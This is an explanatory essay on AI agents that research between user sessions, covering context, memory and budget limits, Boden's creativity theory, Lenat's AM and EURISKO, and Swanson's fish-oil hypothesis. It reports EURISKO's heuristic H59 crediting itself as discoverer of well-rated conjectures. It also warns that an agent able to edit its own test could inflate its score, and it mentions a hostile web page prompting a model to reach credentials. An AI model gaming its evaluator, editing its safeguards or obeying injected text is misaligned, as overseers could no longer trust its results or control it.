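# Limits on AI systems that keep researching between user sessions

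## How an AI system goes on investigating when nobody is using it

Between-session research is investigation that an AI system carries on while no user is interacting with it. For example, a person might set a question in the evening. Overnight, a program starts the AI system at set times, and the system searches documents, runs experiments and writes notes for its own later use. By morning it may have produced a report, a changed piece of software, or only a list of things that did not work. Some commercial assistants already run on a timer. More speculative designs include a "day-dreaming" loop, in which an idle model keeps pairing stored facts to look for a connection worth keeping.

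How far an AI system can get between user sessions depends on what it can read, what it can remember from one stretch of work to the next, what resources it can use, and what people set in advance. A further question is whether an idea it produces that looks original is more than a rearrangement of what it was given.

### The working parts

The core of the system is a large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. By itself, a model answers and stops. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, describes how developers turn it into an agent, mostly by running the same prediction in a loop. At each step, the model receives its instructions, the latest result from outside and a summary of earlier steps. It then produces some reasoning about what to do, followed by a command in computer code. An ordinary program, called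 the harness, runs the command on a closed-off computer, called the sandbox, then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. No step in the loop needs a person, so a scheduler can start it when no user is present.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. These numbers normally stay the same after release, and are then called "frozen weights". An agent that works out a hard request today therefore "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow", in the words of *Learning on the Job* (2026), unless something outside the model has stored what it learned. Researchers are trying to get round this limit. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that introduces a model able to adjust its own weights. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google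 Research method in which a model stops taking input for a while and writes recent information into its long-term parameters. But even an agent built for research may not use such methods. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, kept the weights fixed and let their agent adapt through feedback, stored notes and review by a second model.

A model's context window is all the text it can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens. Accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani judges that a 24-hour run will not fit in any context window now planned.

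A session is one continuous run of a model with a single working context. When it ends, the agent loses any observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning it hasn't saved, according to *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026). A campaign is a whole investigation, which may span many sessions. Huang and colleagues use both words this way, but in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* a "session" is the stored log of everything that happened, which sits outside the context window and survives a crash.

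An agent can continue an investigation across sessions by using a memory store, which holds notes, files or database entries that the agent writes in one session and reads in another. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, describes a tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that remain after the session ends. Some systems also condense recent experience into a shorter memory between sessions, a step known as consolidation.

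The people who set up the run provide the remaining parts. They supply a corpus, the documents or data that the system can search. They choose an evaluator, the fixed test or score used to judge whether a result is an improvement. They set a budget of time, tokens, money or experiments. They also set boundaries by specifying the agent's goal, which tools it may use, which files it may change, whether it can reach the internet and when it must stop.

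### An invented night

Suppose a delivery firm wants shorter routes for its vans. It gives an agent its route-planning program, delivery records from 50 past days and a folder of 400 papers on route planning. The current program's routes for those 50 days total 10,000 km. The scheduler starts a session every hour from 22:00 to 05:00, eight in all, and the firm budgets $40 for model use. Each session has a context window of 100,000 tokens. The agent may edit the planning program and run the test, but it cannot edit the test, access the web or send messages.

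*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that run for tens of hours under a controlling program. The program resets each agent every hour, because agents left in one long session became less active and fell into idle loops. Each session starts with an automatic message reading "Begin". Five minutes before the reset, the agent receives another automatic message with instructions to update its memory files.

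At 22:00 the firm's agent starts with about 5,000 tokens in its window, mostly instructions and descriptions of its tools. At each step, the model produces 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code, and the harness runs the code and returns 5,000 tokens of results, so the window is full after ten steps. The agent spends two steps searching the papers, three editing the program and four running experiments, each of which occupies the firm's computer for ten minutes. In the tenth step it writes a 500-token note. The session used 100,000 tokens, but the next one can start from only this note and the edited program.

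At 10,000 tokens each, the papers total 4 million tokens, forty times the context window, so the agent sees only what its searches return. Two searches a session, at 5,000 tokens each, come to 60,000 tokens over six sessions, or 1.5% of the folder. The searches may never return a paper that describes the same problem in another trade's vocabulary. However well the agent searches, it can't find a method published last month, after the firm filled the folder and the model's training ended.

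The firm judges the experiments by the acceptance rule that Huang and colleagues set out for Épi. A candidate program *x* must first pass a validity check, *V*(*x*) = 1. Its gain over a reference value, *b* − *f*(*x*), must then reach a minimum *δ* set in advance. Here *b* is 10,000 km, *f*(*x*) is the distance under the new program, and *δ* is 50 km. In the second session, one candidate brings the total to 9,970 km, a gain of 30 km, which is too small. Another reaches 9,700 km by leaving two parcels in the depot, so it fails the validity check. Shortly before one o'clock, a third delivers everything in 9,900 km, a gain of 100 km, and is accepted.

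| Session starts | Earlier notes loaded | Experiments so far | Shortest valid total | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | none | 4 | 10,000 km | 6 dollars |
| 23:00 | 1 | 8 | 9,970 km | 12 dollars |
| 00:00 | 1 and 2 | 12 | 9,900 km | 18 dollars |
| 01:00 | 1 to 3 | 16 | 9,900 km | 24 dollars |
| 02:00 | 2 to 4 | 20 | 9,900 km | 30 dollars |
| 03:00 | 3 to 5 | 24 | 9,900 km | 36 dollars |

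At 02:00 the agent runs into the limit on memory. The harness loads only the three newest notes, which no longer include the 22:00 note recording that grouping parcels by postcode made the routes longer. The agent tries that grouping again and wastes an experiment. Real products have similar cut-offs. When Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code starts, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes to itself, whichever comes first. Loading every note would not clearly solve the problem. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that an agent which recalls too many past episodes fills its limited context with irrelevant material, and that out-of-date decisions can mislead it. Anthropic's engineers write in *Scaling Managed Agents* that the underlying difficulty is having to decide what to keep before knowing what later steps will need.

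At 04:00 the scheduler starts nothing, because the money will not cover another session. The sums are simple enough. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) the price is 8 dollars per million tokens of input and 40 dollars per million tokens of output. The harness sends the whole window back to the model at every step, so the inputs run 5,000, then 15,000, and so on up to 95,000 tokens. They add up to 500,000 tokens, or 4 dollars, although the window never holds more than 100,000. Ten outputs of 5,000 tokens cost another 2 dollars. Six sessions come to 36 dollars, and a seventh would take the total to 42. (Discounts for text that the provider has recently processed would lower these figures.)

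In this set-up, a larger context window would ease the memory problem but make the spending problem worse, since the cost of input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 20-step session would fill 200,000 tokens and cost 20 dollars, so the same budget would cover two sessions with 40 steps in total, compared with 60 steps in the shorter sessions. It is also unclear whether extra money would have improved the result. The last three sessions produced nothing better, and such a plateau can mean that the agent is stuck or that little remains to find.

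The agent reaches the last limit at about half past three, when its reasoning suggests that the firm could save more by serving two suburbs from its other depot. The test assigns every parcel to its present depot, and the agent has no permission to change the test, so it puts the idea in the morning report as a suggestion with no figure attached. The firm had a good reason for locking the test, since an agent that can edit its own evaluator can improve its score without shortening any route. But the lock also limited which discoveries the agent could confirm overnight, as did the firm's choice of distance as the goal instead of fuel or drivers' hours.

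Boundaries of this kind can be instructions, which a model may or may not follow, or they can be built into the system. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a built-in boundary. Anthropic's engineers keep passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox, so code the model writes there cannot reach them, even if a hostile web page has prompted the model to try.

### New to whom, and new in what way

The program that saved 100 km combined two methods from the folder. One chooses the order in which to drill holes in a circuit board, and the other divides a city into rounds. No paper in the folder combines them. Whether that makes the program original depends on distinctions made by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science.

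In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if many others had it earlier. It is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it before, as far as anyone knows. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Although Shakespeare had the idea first, the girl has still done something imaginative, provided nobody gave her the parts of the comparison.

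For an AI system, the matching terms are "new to the system" and "new to the world", and both are hard to establish. The firm can search its 400 papers for the joined method, but it cannot easily search the text that trained the model, where an engineer's forum post may describe exactly this method. The agent can also forget what it has tried. At 02:00 the postcode idea was absent from everything in its window, but the same campaign had tried it four hours before, so it was not new to the system. Nor is the method necessarily new to the world, since a logistics company may have used it for years without publishing it. Boden's definition needs the qualifier "so far as we know" because a search can find a predecessor but cannot prove that there was none.

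Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defines them as follows.

- Combinational creativity produces unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, by linking things that previously had only an indirect connection. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is a case of it.
- Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own generative rules, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting. The explorer finds places in the space that nobody had visited, and perhaps its limits, without altering the rules.
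- Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. When chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé changed the rule from open curve to closed curve and opened up a new branch of chemistry.

The circuit-board program is combinational. It would have been exploration if the agent had tuned one of the folder's known methods until it found an unexpectedly good setting. If every method in the folder assumed that a parcel stays in one van, a scheme in which vans meet and swap parcels on the road might count as transformation. The firm's boundaries could rule this out, because a test that records each parcel under a single van would reject the scheme as invalid, however short the routes. A fixed evaluator therefore leaves room for new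 methods but can exclude an idea that changes the question. Boden concedes that the border between exploration and transformation is blurred, because even a trivial rule change makes something new possible. Someone therefore has to judge whether the change was superficial.

The charge of "mere recombination" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that every ingredient was already in the inputs. That is true of the van program, but also of Harvey's pump and of Shakespeare's sleep that knits, and Boden counts Shakespeare's poetic images as H-creative. People's ideas have old parts too, so finding old parts in an idea settles very little. The charge may instead mean that the system combined ideas that had no reason to belong together. Boden agrees that this would not be enough. She writes in the earlier essay that a good combination is not like "shaking marbles in a bag", since some intelligible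 path has to connect the parts. Or the charge may mean that the system copied the finished combination from its inputs. Copying does defeat a claim to originality, and whether it happened is at least partly a matter of fact that one can look up.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. They could combine concepts endlessly, but they lacked the world knowledge that lets a person see which combinations are interesting. Training on most of the web has since given AI systems much of that knowledge. Judging which combinations are worth keeping is a separate skill, and in the invented overnight example the system relied on the firm's test for much of that judgment.

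Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language-model agents already show combinational and exploratory creativity, but not transformational creativity. A model chooses each action by predicting a likely continuation of its prompt, they say, so it follows the patterns it has learned for a subject. The same applies to an agent that invents its own tools, because the same model writes the tools. This argument from how the models work has a gap, because the human writing they learn from includes many records of people breaking rules, and a prediction that is likely word by word can still add up to an idea that nobody has had. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for further training that pushes a model away from the patterns of human text. They also call the problem of testing for transformational creativity open and "potentially unsolvable", so their claim about today's agents is as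 hard to confirm as to refute.

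## AM and EURISKO: early programs left to explore on their own

Long before language models, researchers argued over whether a program's discoveries were already present in what its builder had given it. Much of the debate concerned two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM, which he coded at Stanford in 1975, explored elementary mathematics with no set problem to solve and no defined endpoint. Its successor, EURISKO, ran overnight and designed fleets of futuristic warships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

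### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, such as "set", "union" and "equality". Lenat (1976) explains in his doctoral thesis, *AM*, that he wanted roughly the ideas a four-year-old has, so he left out numbers, arithmetic and proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and numerical "worth". Most slots began blank. All AM did was pick a slot and try to fill or check it, which sometimes produced a new concept with blank slots of its own.

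AM had a few hundred concepts with ten or twenty blank slots each, which made about 4,000 possible tasks, and an average task took 18 seconds of computing. AM narrowed the choice with heuristics, or rules of thumb. The thesis refers to 250 heuristics but prints 242. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part written in the programming language LISP. For example, if AM found very few examples of a concept X, one heuristic proposed the task of generalising X. It also had to attach a reason ("X's are quite rare") and rate that reason from 0 to 1,000.

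The proposed tasks went onto a list, the agenda, and AM ran whichever had the highest priority. The formula was

priority = min(1, √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

where the *R*s are the ratings of the reasons, and *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the type of action, the slot and the concept. Lenat works through the task "check examples of primes", with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The root of the summed squares is 648, which becomes 0.648. Worths of 100, 700 and 800 give 20 + 210 + 400 = 630, so the priority is 408. That number also set the task's budget: a tenth of it in seconds of processor time (about 41) and half of it in units of memory (204).

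"Interestingness" was a set of numbers that AM raised or lowered as results came in. AM had no target theorem, and its only goal was to keep working on highly rated tasks. In principle it could run forever, but in practice, according to a footnote, it ran for "a couple cpu hours".

### From equality to prime numbers

AM first had to develop the concept of numbers. It tested random pairs of structures for equality and found that almost none were equal. The heuristic about rare concepts then led AM to generalise equality, and one of the results was "same size", which holds between any two structures of equal length. Another starting concept, "Canonize", reduced structures to a standard form, so that two had the same size exactly when their standard forms were equal. The standard form was a bag (an unordered collection in which repeats count) of identical T's. The bag (T T T) behaves like the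 number 3, and the user renamed these bags "Numbers".

AM went on to define multiplication, by four different routes, and the coincidence pushed up multiplication's worth. Inverting multiplication gave the ways of factoring a number, and from these AM defined "Divisors-of", the set of numbers that divide a given number evenly. The thesis prints what happened next in one run:

- Task 65 was to fill in examples of Divisors-of. AM found 26 in 9.2 seconds, such as {1, 2, 3, 6} for the number 6.
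- Task 66 was to look at numbers with very few divisors. AM found none with no divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. It then picked one of the 11, the number 49, looked up which other known concepts 49 belonged to, and tested those on the other ten. All of them were perfect squares.
- Task 67 was to take the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every root had exactly two divisors, and squaring a number with two divisors always gave one with three. AM put the chance of coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the interest rating of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user typed in a name for them, "Primes".

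If an operation has many known inputs and some of its outputs are extreme, the heuristic behind task 66 defines a new concept made up of the inputs that give each extreme output. The heuristic does not refer to numbers. Applied to the intersection of sets, where the extreme output is the empty set, it produced the concept of disjoint sets. Lenat considered it unfair to include a heuristic that could guide only one discovery, and this one guided more than one.

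Soon afterwards AM found that each number above 1 in its examples was the product of exactly one bag of primes. This is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which AM could conjecture but not prove. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), and printed a prediction that this would be "cute but useless".

A typical AM run took about an hour of processor time and 200 tasks, and ended with 300 concepts. Of the 185 new ones, Lenat estimated in his thesis that 25 were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. In his conference summary the next year, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat (1977) wrote that AM rediscovers "hundreds of common concepts" in one hour. The thesis estimates suggest a figure nearer 125 for a single run, counting both winners and acceptable concepts, and it isn't clear that all of those were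 common.

Nothing AM found purely on its own was new to the world. It came closest with numbers that each have more divisors than any smaller number. AM defined them and noticed a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat built a small theory on it. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity. In Boden's terms, the idea was at most P-creative, meaning new to its originator.

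### Where AM ran down

AM's results got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and stopped exploring it. It never mastered remainders, "greater than" or greatest common divisors, and got no further in number theory. Towards the end of its best run, it was composing operations with compositions of other operations, and Lenat describes most of the results as losers.

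Lenat blamed AM's heuristics for its limits. They were "compiled hindsight", each summing up what had worked on familiar material. AM's rules dealt with sets, operations and concepts in general. They applied to primes but contained none of a number theorist's specific knowledge of primes, and AM could not write such rules for itself. It could only fill in templates, such as a note that conjectures linking primes to division would probably be interesting. He concluded that this dependence on hindsight would stop AM from "progressing indefinitely far on its own".

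More computing would not obviously have helped. AM's runs ended when memory ran out, but its performance had already begun to degrade by then.

### Turning the heuristics on themselves

Lenat tried to remove this limit with EURISKO, a program in which every heuristic is itself a concept, with slots that other heuristics can inspect and change (Lenat, 1983). A rule for generalising any operation that has often succeeded can then also apply to a successful rule.

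The early attempts failed "time after time" because a heuristic's "if" or "then" part could run to more than a page of LISP, and a random change to that much code usually breaks it. So Lenat divided the two parts into many small slots, each with a fixed purpose, such as specifying what a rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce usable rules. EURISKO also defined new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

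In one experiment, EURISKO modified a heuristic called H12, whose test for potential relevance required several conditions to hold at once, by replacing the AND between the conditions with OR. The new version passed its test much more often but was actually relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each rule only with some probability, recorded how each performed, and kept two.

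Self-revision also caused a new kind of failure. A heuristic called H59 rose to nearly the highest possible worth. The researchers found that whenever a new conjecture was rated highly, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Since the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, they could also change any safeguard written in it. Lenat finally made a small part of the program that the heuristics couldn't change, for much the same reason that the delivery firm in the earlier example locked its test.

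The redesign helped little in mathematics. EURISKO began with AM's set theory and 50 heuristics that Lenat and two colleagues had condensed from most of AM's old rules. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand further concepts and kept 200 as interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was the kind of powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory that AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already searched the field thoroughly, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

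### Fleets designed overnight

EURISKO did better in a less explored field. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, based on the game *Traveller*, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, and design mattered more than tactics. A ship had about 50 parameters, many with ten or more possible values, so there were something like 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. The organisers' own computer model favoured about 20 very large ships, and Lenat gave EURISKO a starting fleet of that kind. He also entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the rules and equipment.

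EURISKO altered a fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for a general rule to explain why the winner had won. It used that rule to guide later alterations. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so one machine could run 24 to 360 of them in a 12-hour night. The work had used 1,300 processor hours by the time of the 1983 paper.

Lenat let EURISKO run all night on one or more machines. Each morning he went through the results, deleted the heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked".

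EURISKO's final fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange and sank 5 of the enemy's 20. But it had far more ships to begin with, and after four exchanges it had 46 left and the enemy had 1. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a beaten fleet and the enemy could not destroy it. A losing player could leave such a ship in front, repair the rest behind it and start again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

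The organisers then banned repairs and changed other rules. For 1982, EURISKO kept its general lessons, such as choosing values near, but not at, an extreme, and won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and unarmoured. According to a second-hand account on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered again, and he agreed to stay away. However, in his own paper, revised in October 1982, Lenat still looked forward to the 1983 event.

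Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and EURISKO, in his own favour. He wrote that EURISKO had produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he had recognised the rest and removed flawed rules that would have wasted much time. In his view, neither could have won alone. This is his judgment rather than a measurement, because he describes no run without the morning pruning. The pruning also did more than save time, because a person who rewards the rules he likes is part of the evaluator, and his taste shapes what the program tries the following night.

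EURISKO's fleets differed from Lenat's starting design in nearly every respect, and nobody connected with the program had played the game before. But the designs followed from the rulebook. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat called such finds loopholes in the game, with little bearing on real navies. More generally, he said that a discovery program with a simulator of Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws or an equivalent form of them, but not at Einstein's. The designs were also partly within other players' reach, since a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981.

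### How much the starting materials contained

The published argument over AM's originality peaked with Ritchie and Hanna's *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), which used the program to illustrate a fault they saw across the field. They thought researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs embodied, which left others little to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

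The thesis gives some grounds for the complaint. Lenat writes that AM received no help from the user in its best run. Yet his task-by-task list of that run shows that AM had to prompt the user for a good way to compute square roots, and that the user also supplied faster procedures for factoring numbers and finding divisors. The divisor procedure arrived six tasks before AM collected examples of primes. It didn't supply the idea of a prime, and AM already had a slow procedure that worked. But each task had a time limit, and the list does not show how far AM would have got without the faster procedure. Lenat also tidied the wording of the printed example and translated some of AM's definitions into ordinary terms. He gives most of the heuristics in condensed English, so a reader cannot tell exactly what the LISP code did.

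The obvious test would have been to remove heuristics one at a time and see which discoveries disappeared. Lenat considered this but put it off, noting that he had added some heuristics to correct a specific problem and that AM had never used others. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a success for its "interesting and novel behavior" but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

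Lenat had meanwhile come to doubt his first explanation, from 1976, which credited the heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gave much of the credit to the closeness between LISP and mathematics. The EURISKO paper sets out the argument. AM stored each concept's definition as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The definition of a set of sets, for example, was equivalent to "*s* is a set, and every member of *s* is a set". Replacing "set" with "list" gives "*s* is a list, and every member of *s* is a list", which is also a sensible concept. AM was making small changes to short LISP programs, and these often produced mathematical ideas because so many such ideas are short when written in LISP.

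Arithmetic was even closer to what AM started with. Lenat himself attached "little significance" to AM's discovery of it, because AM already had the concept of a bag. The task list supports his view. Once a number is represented as a bag of T's, the bag operations he had supplied already do arithmetic, and AM only had to restrict them to numbers.

| Supplied operation on bags | Example with bags of T's | Arithmetic it performs |
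|---|---|---|
| Union | (T T) and (T T T) give (T T T T T) | addition |
| Intersection | (T T) and (T T T) give (T T) | the smaller of two numbers |
| Difference | (T T T) less (T T) gives (T) | subtraction |
| Delete | (T T T) less one T gives (T T) | subtracting 1 |

The LISP explanation accounts for AM's decline as well as its early success. As AM combined concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to long definitions seldom made sense. The explanation also fits what happened when EURISKO's heuristics went from 60-line pieces to 3-line ones. Lenat admitted that this reasoning was circular, since he had drawn the explanation from the same experiences it was meant to explain.

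Still, a good representation alone cannot explain AM's discoveries, because AM also had to choose among possible tasks. When Lenat made AM pick at random from the top 20 tasks on its agenda, AM took about three times as long to reach each major discovery. When he set every starting concept's worth to the same value, kept even the poorest proposals and let AM pick from the entire agenda, it slowed down at least a hundredfold. So the precise ranking mattered little, but AM needed rules that proposed sensible tasks and discarded bad ones.

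In another experiment, Lenat deleted the concept "equality". AM never rebuilt it and never reached numbers. Instead, it explored varieties of data structure and produced many boring results. Even with equality, AM needed a long chain of steps to get from its starting concepts to the theory of primes, so it would be too strong to say that those concepts contained the theory. But the only route AM ever found depended on equality.

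LISP's closeness to mathematics cannot explain EURISKO's *Traveller* fleets or its work on three-dimensional computer chips. In the chip work, EURISKO found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, and roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. In these fields, people had built the representation by hand or tuned it as they went. For example, James Gibbons, an electronics expert, told the chip team that it was working at too low a level of detail, and the team changed the level. Lenat came to think that keeping a suitable representation was "even more necessary" than finding new heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna's criticism makes it hard to tell from the published account how much credit the heuristics, the representation and Lenat's own choices each deserve for AM's results, but it doesn't propose another cause for them.

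### The recovered code

For decades, outsiders could not check that account against the programs. Lenat's files were password-protected in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory until after his death in August 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page about the discovery, lists AM, EURISKO and *Traveller* files among them. white-flame has published the AM files as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running the later program on a modern version of the software it was written for, where it reportedly ran "with almost no changes".

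This shows that EURISKO's code survives and can run, but it does not reproduce its results. The recovered EURISKO may not be the version that won the tournaments, because the files date from Lenat's Stanford years and the fleets evolved on Xerox machines. AM's code could be more informative, because researchers can now compare its heuristics with their English versions in the thesis. They could also remove the heuristics one by one to see whether AM still gets from divisors to primes.

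## What a fixed body of papers can yield: Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis and Kosmos

AM started from concepts that Lenat had chosen. An investigation can also start from published papers that their authors never meant to be combined. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for a circulation disorder by reading articles, without running an experiment. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific presented in November 2025, automates a related process. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and analyses a dataset. Both cases raise the question of how much more can be learned by continuing to work on material that does not change.

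### Two literatures that did not cite each other

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, small arteries in the fingers close up in the cold and blood stops flowing. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how Swanson connected this disorder to fish oil. He searched for articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was thicker than normal and their red cells less flexible. He then searched the literature on blood, skipping titles that referred to Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. No published work had connected the two findings.

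The pattern is that if A changes B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. Here A is fish oil, B is the thickness of the blood and C is Raynaud's. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) looked for pairs of literatures that are both complementary and "noninteractive". Complementary literatures together support an inference that neither supports alone. Noninteractive literatures don't cite each other, and other articles seldom or never cite them together.

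The second condition is a test of novelty. If hardly anyone has cited both literatures, probably nobody has considered them together. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that someone may have had the idea privately, so they claim only that it is missing from the printed record. This claim is weaker than "new to the world", but a literature search can support it. In Boden's terms, the idea is a combination, and the thickness of the blood is the intelligible path between its parts.

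Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote that joining two literatures draws attention to a link between A and C that may deserve study, but does not "prove" it. The link could be false for several reasons. Thick blood might result from Raynaud's and play no part in causing attacks. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or have a second effect that cancels the benefit.

### What the clinical trial added

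In April 1988 Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. Swanson presented the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), but he did not claim that his earlier article had prompted it.

The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes a double-blind test in which patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers measured blood flow in the patients' fingers, in air and in water as cold as 10 °C, and timed how long the flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

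The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own. Of the 11 fish-oil patients in this group who had an attack in the first test, five had none when the researchers repeated the test at six or 12 weeks, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

The trial's support is modest because the groups were small and the two results have p-values of 0.04 and 0.05, at the edge of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Swanson's A-B-C argument had suggested a possible benefit for Raynaud's patients in general, and it took measurements on patients to find that the benefit might be confined to one form of the disorder.

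By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven such cases. In one, they listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. More than 12 research groups later reported magnesium deficiency in migraine patients or improvement when patients took magnesium. The abstract of their 1996 paper refers to corroboration in "several cases", but the paper describes supporting results for only the fish-oil and magnesium hypotheses.

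The same body of papers can also support opposite conclusions. Earlier studies suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect, apparently unreported argument that it could worsen patients' thinking. Both effects may be real, and combining the papers could not show which was larger.

### Picking one link out of thousands

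Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called ARROWSMITH to help with the search. It used MEDLINE, a database that then held 8 million records of biomedical articles. Given a problem C, the program could suggest candidates for A. Given both A and C, it listed the words that appeared in the titles of both literatures, after removing about 5,000 common ones. A person then read the matching titles and looked for an argument. Swanson and Smalheiser left this step to people because, they wrote, recognising a meaningful association takes "a high level of subject expertise".

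Later attempts to automate the choice show how much that person contributed. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked every concept connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more elaborate statistical measure. Some of the concepts ranked above it were already known to be linked to Raynaud's.

*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports a cleaner test, which used only records from before 1986. Fish oil ranked 141st with all 1,852 linking concepts included. A trained filter, a restriction to relevant types of concept and a different ranking rule raised it to 45th. Someone working down the improved list would still have reached 44 other candidates first, and checking each one properly could take a clinical trial. The problem gets worse as a corpus grows, because the number of possible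 pairs grows much faster than the number of papers.

It is also unclear how much the literature led Swanson himself to choose fish oil. *EpiphaNet* presents the discovery as starting from Raynaud's and ending at fish oil. But according to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Swanson did not use this open-ended form of search for his fish-oil and magnesium discoveries. If he already suspected fish oil and looked for evidence connecting it to Raynaud's, he chose the candidate himself and used the papers to argue for it.

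### A limit on processing fixed data

Information theory gives a precise version of the limit that Swanson met. Let *W* be the state of the world, *D* the data a system has, and *f*(*D*) whatever the system makes from those data. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *D*) is the average number of bits by which seeing *D* reduces uncertainty about *W*, where one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The data processing inequality states that

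*I*(*W*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*).

No summary, calculation or chain of reasoning applied to *D* can contain more information about *W* than *D* does. This holds however long the computation runs, and even if the system makes random choices, provided the source of randomness does not depend on *W*.

As a toy version of the fish-oil case, take three facts that are independent of one another and each as likely to be true as false:

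- *x*: fish oil thins the blood.
- *y*: thinner blood helps Raynaud's patients.
- *z*: fish oil has another effect that cancels the benefit.

Fish oil helps only if *x* and *y* are true and *z* is false, so before anyone reads anything the chance that it helps is 1/8. Suppose one literature correctly reports that *x* is true and another that *y* is true. Someone who reads only one of them should put the chance at 1/4, and someone who reads both should put it at 1/2. Together, the two literatures provide two of the three bits needed to determine whether fish oil helps. Studying them further leaves the chance at 1/2 because no article bears on *z*, but a trial can supply the missing bit.

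In this example, a reader who combines the literatures learns something that readers of only one did not know, although the corpus already contained the information. Recording only whether *x* and *y* are both true would lose information, because that conclusion carries 0.81 bits on average, compared with two bits for the separate facts.

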